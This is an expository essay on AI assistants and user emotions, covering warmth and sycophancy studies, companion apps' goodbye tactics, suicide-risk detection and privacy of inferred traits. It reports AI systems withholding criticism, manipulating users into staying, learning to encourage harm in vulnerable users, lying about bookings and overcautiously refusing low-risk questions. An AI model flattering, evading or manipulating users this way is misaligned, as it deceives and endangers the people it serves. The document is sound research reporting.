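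Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so the warm models' extra errors probably came from the warmth rather than the retraining. Using standing instructions to tell a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on knowledge, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed most of the problem.

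The models in this experiment were warm to all users, whatever their mood. The result for sadness still matters for adaptive systems, because a system that becomes warmer when it detects sadness adds warmth where warmth did the most damage. Large developers use more elaborate training than this and may avoid some of the loss, but a small company adapting an existing model for a companion app probably trains it much as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

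### Softened criticism

A reply can mislead without saying anything false if it leaves out an unwelcome judgement. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, using 200 Reddit posts in which people described a personal conflict and asked whether they had behaved badly. Seven models first judged each post as a story about somebody else, then received the same post as a message from the user.

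In one post, the writer described serving on a jury, recognising the defendant as a bully from college, telling nobody and pushing for a conviction. A model that judged the post as someone else's story called this conduct "highly unethical". When the post came from a user who had supposedly been feeling sad, the reply was that it was natural to have feelings about the outcome.

Even without any mention of emotion, the models withheld between 28 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) of their criticisms from the user. The instructions may explain part of this, because the researchers explicitly asked for comments on the stranger's behaviour but sent the user's version with no added request.

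The comparison between emotions avoids that problem, because the user's message stayed the same. Li and colleagues added a note about how the user had been feeling lately to the model's standing instructions. The share of criticisms that the models withheld rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose by between 17 and 25 points whatever the emotion.

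The effect of joy suggests that sympathy for unhappy users is only part of the explanation. Any personal remark about the user might make a reply softer. The researchers compared each emotion with no remark, so the experiment can't separate the effect of emotion from that of knowing something personal.

Li and colleagues also tested models on 400 posts that expressed unpopular opinions. Models rarely switched from disagreeing to agreeing. More often they stopped taking a position, for instance by moving to a broader, safer subject. Among the opinions GPT-4o had disagreed with, the share that got an evasive reply rose by 63 percentage points when the note described the user as angry, though this figure rests on only about 38 posts. Evasion is worrying because it can look like balance and give users no hint that the model had an objection, whereas they can argue with flattery if they recognise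 it.

### Why the effect is hard to see on standard tests

Other research suggests that a user's emotions make little difference to how accurately a model answers. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put short emotional sentences in front of questions from six standard tests, including school mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension, and accuracy usually changed very little. On the mathematics test, no emotional sentence moved any of four models' scores by more than 1.8 percentage points. On the medical test, stronger wording, such as "extremely angry" instead of "angry", had little additional effect. Results varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt.

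Zhao and colleagues tested models on questions with fixed correct answers, such as arithmetic problems, where a correct answer would be unlikely to offend the user. The emotional sentences mostly expressed feelings about the question or about having it solved, rather than personal troubles. The models also had no extra training in warmth. By contrast, Li and colleagues measured whether replies included criticism of the user, and Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest losses when users were sad or had already stated a wrong belief.

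The experiments suggest that an emotional remark affects a model's ability to work out an answer less than it affects whether the reply includes something the user won't like. For the 1 a.m. message, an assistant would probably find the same fault whether the programmer was polite or angry, but it might be less likely to tell an angry programmer that their own edit had caused it. Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so developers need to test newer ones before assuming that either pattern still holds.

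### Companion apps and the user who says goodbye

Softening the replies to please the user makes the answers worse. Some companion apps go further and use emotion to keep people from leaving the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps to a user saying goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before saying it was leaving.

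Five of the apps averaged 37 per cent of replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure, from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used them, which shows that a companion app can let people leave without these tactics. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31 per cent. The audit cannot show that the companies planned these replies. Some of the apps offer user-created characters, and a possessive reply may come from the character.

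De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
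| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 70 |

People who received the most effective reply had no stronger intention to quit than those who received the neutral one. A company that watched only for complaints would therefore remove the clumsy tactics and keep the most effective one. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while the more forceful replies made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of those who sent further messages, 75 per cent repeated that they wanted to leave.

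The participants were paid for their time and said goodbye because they were instructed to, so they may have had less reason to leave than someone who needed to go. Even the strongest tactic kept them for less than an extra minute and a half on average. The harm to one person on one evening is small, but an app can use the tactic every night on millions of people.

### Models that learn whom to target

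A developer can also create emotional targeting unintentionally. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and the others rewarded it for sensible advice.

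The model learned to tell the two groups apart from what users revealed about themselves, even when only 2 per cent of them rewarded encouragement. It encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. In the main experiment, the vulnerable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify, but the result held without that hint.

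Ordinary checks could easily miss this. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 13 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 100) that none of them involves a vulnerable user. With 50 conversations, the chance is 36 per cent. Williams and colleagues' trained model also scored about the same as the original on published tests for flattery and toxic language.

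Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to improve the therapy chatbot. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but changed the form of the harm in others. For example, a booking assistant stopped lying about having made a booking, but instead talked users out of booking after the system failed.

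The experiment used a small model and simulated users whose preferences the researchers had chosen, so it shows what can happen but not how often. Rewarding the model for satisfied users was enough to make it treat vulnerable users differently, even though it had no separate emotion detector and no instruction to look for weakness. A company that promises not to "use emotion recognition" could therefore still sell a system that does this.

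### Mood in advertising

The best-known case in advertising dates from 2017, when *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document, prepared for advertisers, that described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state and had never used the analysis to target advertisements. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate committee in 2025 that the company had shared such information with advertisers so that they could, for example, advertise beauty products to girls who had deleted a selfie. Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected this testimony.

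The document shows that Facebook saw commercial value in inferring mood, but the public record does not show how far advertisers used it, whether such advertisements sell more, or whether the inferences were right. *The New York Times* has openly sold a milder version, in which advertisers can choose articles that software predicts will evoke a particular emotion. This method needs no profile of the reader, so it is harder to use against one vulnerable person.

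Companies could have less need to guess people's emotions if people describe them to chatbots. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements in many countries. It says it excludes sensitive subjects such as health and religion, but much of what people say about a bad week falls outside those subjects.

### Whether asking avoids manipulation

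Asking users how they feel avoids secret inference, but a dishonest company can exploit their answers as easily as a guess, and probably more effectively. Language models often misread emotions, so a seller looking for lonely customers will waste less effort if the customers say they are lonely.

Companion apps already exploit things that users state openly. When someone types "I'm going to head off now," an app can use that statement as the cue for a manipulative reply, without having to infer that they intend to leave.

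Users' honest answers about their feelings can lower the quality of an assistant's reply, even when nobody wants to exploit them. Li and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which users mentioned their feelings in an earlier message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 softened its judgements significantly more in this version than when its standing instructions contained the same information. When users said they were distressed, the share of criticisms it withheld rose by 16 percentage points. Asking users how they feel at the start of a conversation may therefore make an assistant's later advice less candid.

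Asking still gives users some protection. They can refuse or answer vaguely, and because they know what they have shared, they can become suspicious when an advertisement for comfort food follows a remark about a breakup. If the system silently guesses how they feel, they have nothing to connect to the advertisement. And if the system said it was asking only to decide how much detail to give, a company that uses the answer for sales has broken a specific promise that a customer or regulator can cite.

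This protection is weaker when the question is part of the sales technique, or when a company uses the answer months later. It also depends on the user realising that the reply has changed. Asking about the task is less risky because the answer gives a company much less to exploit.

### A paired-request test

A reviewer can check for many of these problems by sending a system the same request with and without an emotional cue. The tone of the two responses may differ, but the facts, risks and recommendations should stay the same unless the cue changes what the user needs.

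1. Collect requests for which a good reply must include something unwelcome, such as a flaw in the user's plan, a correction of a false belief or advice not to buy. Simple factual questions will probably reveal little, as Zhao and colleagues' results suggest.
2. Before seeing any replies, write down the essential facts, risks and recommendation for each request.
3. Make three versions of each request. One has no addition, one has a neutral personal remark ("I've been reorganising my kitchen this week"), and one has an emotional remark ("I've been really lonely this week"). The neutral version shows whether any personal detail has the same effect.
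4. Leave the rest of the request unchanged. When Zhao and colleagues reworded mathematics questions as well as adding emotion, scores fell by between 1.3 and 7.8 points, far more than emotion alone usually caused.
5. Put the remark in the user's message in some trials and in the system's stored notes about the user in others, because a model may respond differently to the two.
6. Send each version several times, since replies vary by chance. Have people who don't know which version they are reading mark whether each essential point is present. If a language model does the marking, check a sample by hand.

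Suppose a reviewer has 200 requests, each with one essential warning, and gets these results from one reply to each version:

| Where the warning appeared | Requests |
|---|---|
| In both replies | 150 |
| Only in the reply to the plain request | 24 |
| Only in the reply to the emotional request | 6 |
| In neither reply | 20 |

The system gave the warning in 87 per cent of replies to plain requests and 78 per cent of replies to emotional ones. For 30 requests, only one of the two versions got the warning. If emotion made no difference, the warning should be missing about equally often from each version. Instead, it was missing from 24 replies to the emotional version and 6 replies to the plain one. A split this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 700 tests. The reviewer should then make the same comparison with the neutral remark before attributing the difference to emotion.

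Some cues change the right answer. If a programmer asks an assistant to alter a live database and says they have been awake for 30 hours, the assistant has a good reason to suggest waiting. An expert should decide which cues justify a different recommendation before seeing the assistant's replies. As a rule, a system may mention an extra risk or reorder its points, but it needs a much better reason to remove a warning. If someone is too upset to read a long reply, the system can give the warning first and the explanation later.

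Reviewers need extra checks to detect attempts to influence users. They can compare the prices, products and upgrades that the system offers in each version. They can also end some conversations with a goodbye to see whether the system gives a new reason to stay. They should include remarks that suggest dependence, such as "you're the only one I can talk to", because random samples may contain few of them.

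If the test finds missing warnings, the developer could have the system write a plain answer first and then adjust only its tone, with a final check that every essential point remains. That check is worth keeping because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training on replies meant to preserve every fact still made models less accurate. The reviewer should run the paired test again whenever the developer retrains the system on user ratings, because a model can learn to respond to cues that were harmless in the previous version.

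## Responding to signs that a user may be in danger

If the programmer writes "I can't do this any more", they may be fed up with the script or thinking about suicide. An assistant that waits for people to say which will miss some of those at risk. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* notes that people often do not mention suicidal thoughts unprompted, because these still carry a heavy stigma. The study tested models that used adults' written answers to estimate how much mental health support each person needed. The simpler model was accurate overall but tended to miss suicidal thoughts, and adding one explicit question about suicide improved it significantly. Part of that gain arose because the models were compared with therapists' judgments of need, which the therapists made right after assessing each person's suicidality.

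An assistant that acts on signs alone will raise false alarms, because most people who write a sentence like the programmer's are in no danger, and some who write about death are grieving or working on a crime novel. The assistant therefore has to notice the sign and then ask about it.

### Why most alarms are false

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people a week at the time. The figure excludes users who are at risk but give no explicit sign, so the true share in danger may be higher.

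Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users and 0.15 per cent of them, or 1,500 people, are in danger. Its detector has a *sensitivity* of 90 per cent, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of the people in danger, and a *specificity* of 99 per cent, meaning that it leaves 99 per cent of everyone else unflagged. The chatbot then asks each flagged person directly whether they are thinking about suicide. This question has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. All four accuracy figures are invented and fairly generous.

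| Group | In danger | Not in danger | Share in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% |
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Flagged, then answered yes | 1,080 | 499 | 68% |
| Flagged, then answered no | 270 | 9,486 | 2.8% |
| Never flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 0.015% |

Only 12 per cent of the flags are right, because wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the nearly one million people who are not in danger produces far more flags than there are people in danger. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing the problem to testing for a rare disease. Raising the detector's sensitivity to 99 per cent would increase the share of correct flags only to 13 per cent, while raising its specificity to 99.9 per cent would increase it to 57 per cent.

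Asking flagged users about suicide raises the share of identified users who are in danger from 12 to 68 per cent, but 270 people in danger say no. The detector never flagged another 150, so the system misses 420 of the 1,500 people in danger. Asking everyone without a detector would miss only 300, but it would also mean asking 998,500 people a week about suicide who did not need the question, and only 2.3 per cent of those who said yes would be in danger.

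The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent of the question's, so the question works as well on flagged people as on anyone else. The errors are probably related. The detector may flag many people who are depressed but not suicidal, and some of them may say yes to a loosely worded question. If the question correctly cleared only 80 per cent of the people flagged by mistake, the share of yes answers that were correct would fall from 68 to 35 per cent. But people who write openly enough for a detector to notice may also be more willing to answer truthfully, and the question would then miss fewer than 270 suicidal people.

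A flagged user who says "no" when asked is still about 18 times as likely to be in danger as the average user. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* explains that patients may be ambivalent and disclose only part of what they think, or may have decided to attempt suicide and do everything they can to hide it. Suicidal thoughts can also change quickly, so a truthful answer may soon be out of date.

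Professionals also find it hard to tell who is in danger. *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts* (McCabe, Garside and colleagues, 2016) cites a British inquiry which found that mental health services had classed most people who died by suicide as "low risk" at their final contact. The assessments may still be useful, because if the low-risk group is much larger than the others, it can account for most of the deaths even though each person in it is safer.

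### Flags in real conversations

Some developers use a second program to check messages that a first program has flagged as possible signs of danger. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. A fast model flags messages and is meant to miss as few signs of risk as possible. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages for false alarms. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. The chatbot can also offer such resources, whether or not the banner appears.

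To look for missed cases, the researchers had another language model read 10,000 real conversations four times each. It flagged 576 at least once. The safety system had already flagged 300 of these, and two psychologists read the other 276. They found no risk of suicide or self-harm in 231, or 84 per cent. The share of wrong flags among all 576 may be much lower, because the 300 that both systems flagged probably included most of the clear cases. But even if all 300 were real, 40 per cent of the model's flags were wrong. The conversations came from a mental health app, where risk should be more common than in a general chatbot.

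For a second batch of 10,000 conversations, the researchers counted a flag only if the model raised it in at least three of its four readings. This left 68 for the psychologists to review, and they found no risk in 33. The stricter rule reduced false alarms, but nobody knows how many real cases it dropped.

Across both batches, the psychologists found 80 conversations with real risk that the safety system had missed. Ash, the chatbot, had given crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-harm, not suicide. In one, the user had written only the letters "SH" in a last message. In the other two, Ash responded to the self-harm but gave no crisis line. Another user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When this user later used the code alone, the safety system did not react, but Ash understood it and gave crisis resources. Two detectors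 that fail in different ways can therefore each catch cases the other misses.

These results are encouraging but incomplete. Nobody read the conversations that the language model had not flagged, so there may have been more than three failures. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. A second program that reads the same words also can't detect what the person has left out, but asking them might reveal it.

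### Whether asking about suicide does harm

Many people fear that asking someone about suicide will give them the idea. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* reports a 2015 survey in which 65 per cent of research ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase the risk to participants.

The evidence does not suggest that asking people about suicide makes them more suicidal. In 2014 Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of people who had answered questions about suicide, and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. In one of the strongest experiments, from 2005, Madelyn Gould and colleagues gave 2,342 New York high school students a survey that either included questions about suicide or left them out. Two days later, the students who had been asked about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal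 than the rest. Among students with depression, those who had been asked seemed less distressed than those who had not. A 2018 meta-analysis by Courtney Blades and colleagues found that taking part in research on suicide slightly reduced suicidal thoughts on average.

The review that reports the ethics survey makes the stronger claim that discussing suicide with patients often reduces distress and suicidal thoughts. It also cites a study in which 17 of 20 patients with bipolar disorder did not find the subject distressing to talk about. A benefit is plausible but less certain than the absence of harm, because people often enter such studies when they feel worst and would have improved anyway.

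These findings concern questions from clinicians and researchers, who usually have a plan for anyone who says yes. A chatbot that asks and then only gives a phone number offers much less. The findings also do not extend to every question about feelings. Kassam and Mendes found that angry people who rated their emotions had a response that looked harmful, so a designer cannot cite the research on suicide to defend a daily mood survey.

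A suitable question for the programmer might be "Do you mean the script, or are you having thoughts of suicide?" It is direct, and someone who only meant the script can say so without embarrassment. "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" is worse because it encourages the user to say no.

### How well chatbots follow up

VERA-MH, an open-source test led by the mental health company Spring Health, measures whether chatbots ask users directly about suicide risk. A language model plays a user with a given level of suicide risk and a given willingness to talk about it. Another model grades the chatbot on whether it detects possible risk, confirms it, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and stays within the limits of an AI. To get the best grade for confirming risk, the chatbot must ask at least one clear, direct question when one is needed.

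Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared the automatic grades with those of clinicians on 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In half of the conversations, the automatic grader found that the chatbot had failed to confirm whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, which counts as a high potential for harm. Other failures were less common:

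| Failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Did not confirm suicidal thoughts or current safety | 50% |
| Did not suggest both mental health care and a trusted person | 23% |
| Gave no specific, valid 24-hour crisis service | 12% |
| Shared information about possible suicide methods | 2% |

The chatbots were much better at avoiding dangerous content than at finding out whether the user was in danger. When the automatic grader's ratings for confirming risk differed from the clinicians' consensus, they were more often too lenient than too harsh.

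The clinicians also disagreed about a quarter of the time. The most common disagreement was over responses that one clinician called best practice and another thought had a high potential for harm. The clinicians rated the simulated users' writing style as only somewhat realistic, and the users were as open as instructed in 37 per cent of ratings. This mismatch matters because danger is hardest to detect in guarded users.

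*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) has since expanded the test from 10 simulated users to 100, of whom 90 have some level of suicide risk and ten have none. A chatbot that asked every user about suicide would therefore ask needlessly in a tenth of the test conversations, compared with more than 99 per cent in the worked example. The grading also treats an unnecessary safety question as a minor fault and a missed sign as a serious one. That is reasonable for a single conversation, but a chatbot trained only to do well on VERA-MH could ask far too often. Spring Health has used the test on its own product, and *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* (Mathew) reports that the product's score rose from 76 to 82 out of 100 after changes. The company helped write the test and sells the product, so an outside group should repeat the measurement.

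Other tests also found that chatbots handle obvious danger better than hints. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025) describes a 2025 RAND study in which researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots generally did well on the questions that clinicians considered least and most risky. Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. On questions rated high but not very high risk, GPT-5 answered directly 34 per cent of the time, GPT-5.1 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 56 per cent.

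A direct answer is sometimes the right response. One medium-risk question came from someone who said they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, and a chatbot that avoided answering would let that person down. Ash never answered the high-risk questions directly, but it also directly answered only 5 per cent of the very low-risk ones. It would look cautious in a table of results, but it would be useless to a student writing an essay on suicide prevention.

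Specialised apps have done badly too. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) covers a 2025 test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. None responded adequately to messages from a simulated suicidal user; 15 gave marginal responses and 14 gave inadequate ones. Of the 23 that gave an emergency number, 18 first gave one for the wrong country. Developers can fix that error far more easily than they can improve a detector.

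A chatbot can also detect danger and then withdraw from the user. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) evaluated, with clinicians' help, how language models respond to signals of suicide risk. Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* reports such a withdrawal. A person who has just answered a hard question honestly may take this as a reason not to do so again.

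In the most recent large test, the non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But most were too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies urged the user to seek support but also supplied the note.

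This failure is especially relevant to assistants that do work for people. Treating a message as a task helps a programmer whose script has failed, but it becomes dangerous when the task itself is a sign that the user may be at risk. The assistant then needs to ask whether the user is safe before doing the task, because adding a hotline number to the finished note does not solve the problem.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic, including 300 role plays about suicide that 50 clinicians designed. The chatbots handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. They did worse on eating disorders, where users may present a warning sign as fitness or discipline.

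### What false alarms and misses cost

A user can die if a chatbot misses a sign of danger. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. According to Northeastern Global News, they alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, advised him on methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. OpenAI denied responsibility. If the allegations are right, the failure went well beyond missing a sign, since Raine had discussed suicide openly with the chatbot.

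A false alarm does less harm than a missed case, but false alarms happen to many more people. In the worked example, the assistant would needlessly question roughly seven people for each person in danger it flagged. Most would probably not mind much. But someone who mentions a dead parent and gets a crisis script may feel unheard and may learn which words to avoid. If that person is later in danger, the detector will have less evidence of it.

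Stamatis and colleagues list more serious harms from false alarms in ordinary care, including needless hospital stays, distress and expense, but consider these risks much smaller with AI. That is true only if the AI's response stays within the chat. A message to a parent or partner can reveal something the user had good reason to hide, and nobody can take it back. Accuracy therefore matters more under China's rules, which require providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact in grave cases.

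How certain a system should be that a user is in danger depends on what it would do in response. If asking someone in danger does 200 times as much good as asking someone else does harm, asking is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 0.5 per cent. That covers flagged users (12 per cent) but not users in general (0.15 per cent). If alerting a relative does five times as much good when the danger is real as it does harm when it is not, an alert would need a chance of at least 17 per cent. A flag alone would not justify an alert, but a flag and a "yes" from the user would. People will disagree about the ratios, and a developer should write down its own before choosing a threshold.

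If the user answers no, the assistant should return to the user's original request, perhaps after mentioning once where they can find support. It should ask again if a new sign appears, but not merely because it doubts the answer. If the user answers yes, it should find out whether the danger is immediate, give a crisis number that works where the user lives, encourage them to be with someone, and keep the conversation going.

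### Moving the conversation to another model

OpenAI's first large-scale response relied on signs in the conversation rather than questions to the user. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), in September 2025 the company began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently. Users could therefore receive an answer from a model they had not picked.

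Many users objected when they noticed. Some paid for ChatGPT mainly to use GPT-4o, whose warmth they liked. They complained that the system replaced it without telling them, sometimes after a message that was emotional but showed no sign of danger. Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switched models message by message and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. But users with no reason to suspect a switch had little reason to ask.

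Routing is still easier to defend than most responses to a weak sign, because a false alarm means a slower or cooler reply, while a correct one may bring a much better answer. OpenAI tested its October 2025 version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. According to the company's automatic grading, the model behaved as intended in 91 per cent of them, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. Clinicians who judged responses in this area and two related ones agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the standard for a good response is uncertain.

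The objection to switching models secretly is stronger than the objection to switching them at all. A user who notices only a change of tone may think the assistant has turned cold just when they confided in it. OpenAI could have avoided much of this misunderstanding by showing a short, neutral notice that another model was answering, without wrongly telling seven in eight recipients that they seemed suicidal.

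### Alerting someone the user has chosen

In May 2026 OpenAI added a response that reaches outside the chat. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how it works:

1. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the automatic system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
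3. A small team of trained people reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. It includes no part of the conversation.

This design addresses several harms of a false alarm. The user has agreed in advance and chosen a safe contact, and a human reviewer checks the system's guess. The warning also gives the user a chance to explain, although OpenAI does not say that an objection will stop the notification. But a user determined to hide their plans gets the same warning. OpenAI concedes that a notification may not always reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

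A small team could not review every flag from a detector like the one in the worked example. With 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's number in October 2025, that detector would produce about nine million flags a week. If the team reviewed only the people who said yes when asked, it would still have more than 1.2 million cases a week. Trusted Contact can work only because few users have enrolled, because the threshold for review is much higher, or both. A higher threshold reduces unwanted alerts but also misses more people in danger.

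The larger weakness is that users have to set the feature up beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that this may be hard for someone already in crisis. People who have nobody to name cannot use the feature, and they may be among those most at risk. OpenAI could offer it to everyone at a calm moment, such as when they open an account, instead of leaving it in the settings. For users without a contact, the assistant still has to rely on asking them itself and giving them a crisis line.

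## Deciding what to record and what to tell the user

After the session, the assistant's developer has to decide what to do with the guess that the programmer was frustrated. The programmer never chose to give that information, and can't refuse if they don't know the guess exists. Asking would have let them refuse, but an answer like "Sorry, up since five and my ex's lawyer keeps emailing" might have revealed far more about them, and about their ex, than a record of "frustrated, 80 per cent", which could describe anybody.

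If an employer or a court obtains the record, users will find it harder to disown their own words than to dismiss a program's guess as a mistake. A narrow question about the task avoids most of this risk.

### What models can infer from ordinary text

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and had them guess eight attributes, including age, income and location. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95 per cent of the time. It cost about a hundredth as much as using human readers. GPT-4 inferred that one commenter lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn". Software that removes personal details from text did not prevent these inferences, because the models could still use clues such as local phrases.

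The researchers labelled the attributes themselves by reading the comments, sometimes with a web search. The 85 per cent therefore measures agreement with careful readers, as most emotion recognition scores do. Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot with hidden instructions to draw out personal facts through harmless-looking questions, and found that current models could already do this.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested newer models on more sensitive material. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a chat with GPT-5.4. They told Claude to treat personal details as private by default. GPT-5.4 then read each chat and tried to infer 21 attributes. On average, it guessed at nine of them per chat, and 76.5 per cent of its first guesses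 were right. All but one of the chats exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute.

GPT-5.4 was much better at inferring people's histories than their current state:

| Attribute | First guesses that were right |
|---|---|
| Current or past mental health conditions | 95% |
| Counselling in the past 12 months | 92% |
| Level of distress (low, moderate or serious) | 65% |
| How often the person felt depressed | 51% |
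| How often they got social or emotional support | 40% |

The three levels of distress were equally common, so random guessing would have been right a third of the time. A system can therefore be mediocre at judging how someone feels and still compile a fairly accurate medical history.

These simulated chats probably exaggerate the risk to mental health information. They revealed how depressed the person was 86 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for real counselling transcripts. They revealed age and sex less often than the transcripts did. Exposure was about the same at every level of distress, so a developer who adds privacy safeguards only when a user seems upset will miss many of the people who need them.

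### Passing guesses and stored labels

When a language model reads the 1 a.m. message, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce its reply. Some patterns in these numbers may correspond to an annoyed or tired user. The numbers are temporary, so the model has to calculate them again the next time it reads the message. But a stored label, such as "gets frustrated easily", remains after the conversation ends, and a hacker can steal it.

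Deleting a mood label gives limited protection if the company keeps the transcript. The models tested by Staab, Wang and their colleagues all worked from saved text, so the company could recreate the label next year with a better model. A company that promises not to store emotions therefore also needs to limit how long it keeps messages.

Current products store such labels. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 users, who had requested their data under the GDPR and donated it. Only 4 per cent of the memories followed an explicit request to remember something. About half of all the memories contained psychological information, mostly wishes and goals, and about 7 per cent contained emotions. One recorded that the user had been lonely at times despite having friends and family.

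Most of the memories were faithful to what users had written, but 9 per cent had weak or no support. Some of these may have come from uploaded files that the researchers' checking model did not have access to. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec warns against inferring a lasting preference from a single request like this.

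Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found much the same in 7,051 memories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 95 per cent of them saved without a request. Some memories recorded a passing symptom as a trait of the user, such as "experiences a persistent dry cough". Zaman and Hoque also say that memory disproportionately retains high-risk information, but their figures don't support this. About 3.6 per cent of memories fell into their two highest risk levels, the same share as for whole conversations. The greater concern is that a memory can affect every later chat, while a remark in an old conversation may never come up again.

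### Showing people the model's picture of them

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype that showed users a model's temporary representation of them. It used a version of Llama 2. The researchers added an unfinished sentence after the user's latest message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the model's activations at the end of it. Simple classifiers called *linear probes*, trained on thousands of invented conversations, converted the activations into a percentage for each category. A panel beside the chat showed the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. If the user changed a value, the system shifted the activations toward the new value before the model answered again.

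Changing these values altered the facts in the replies as well as their tone. The chatbot suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's status to "low", it said there were none. A participant who did the same while planning ten days in the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary. Without the panel, a user would have had no reason to connect either answer to a guess about their income.

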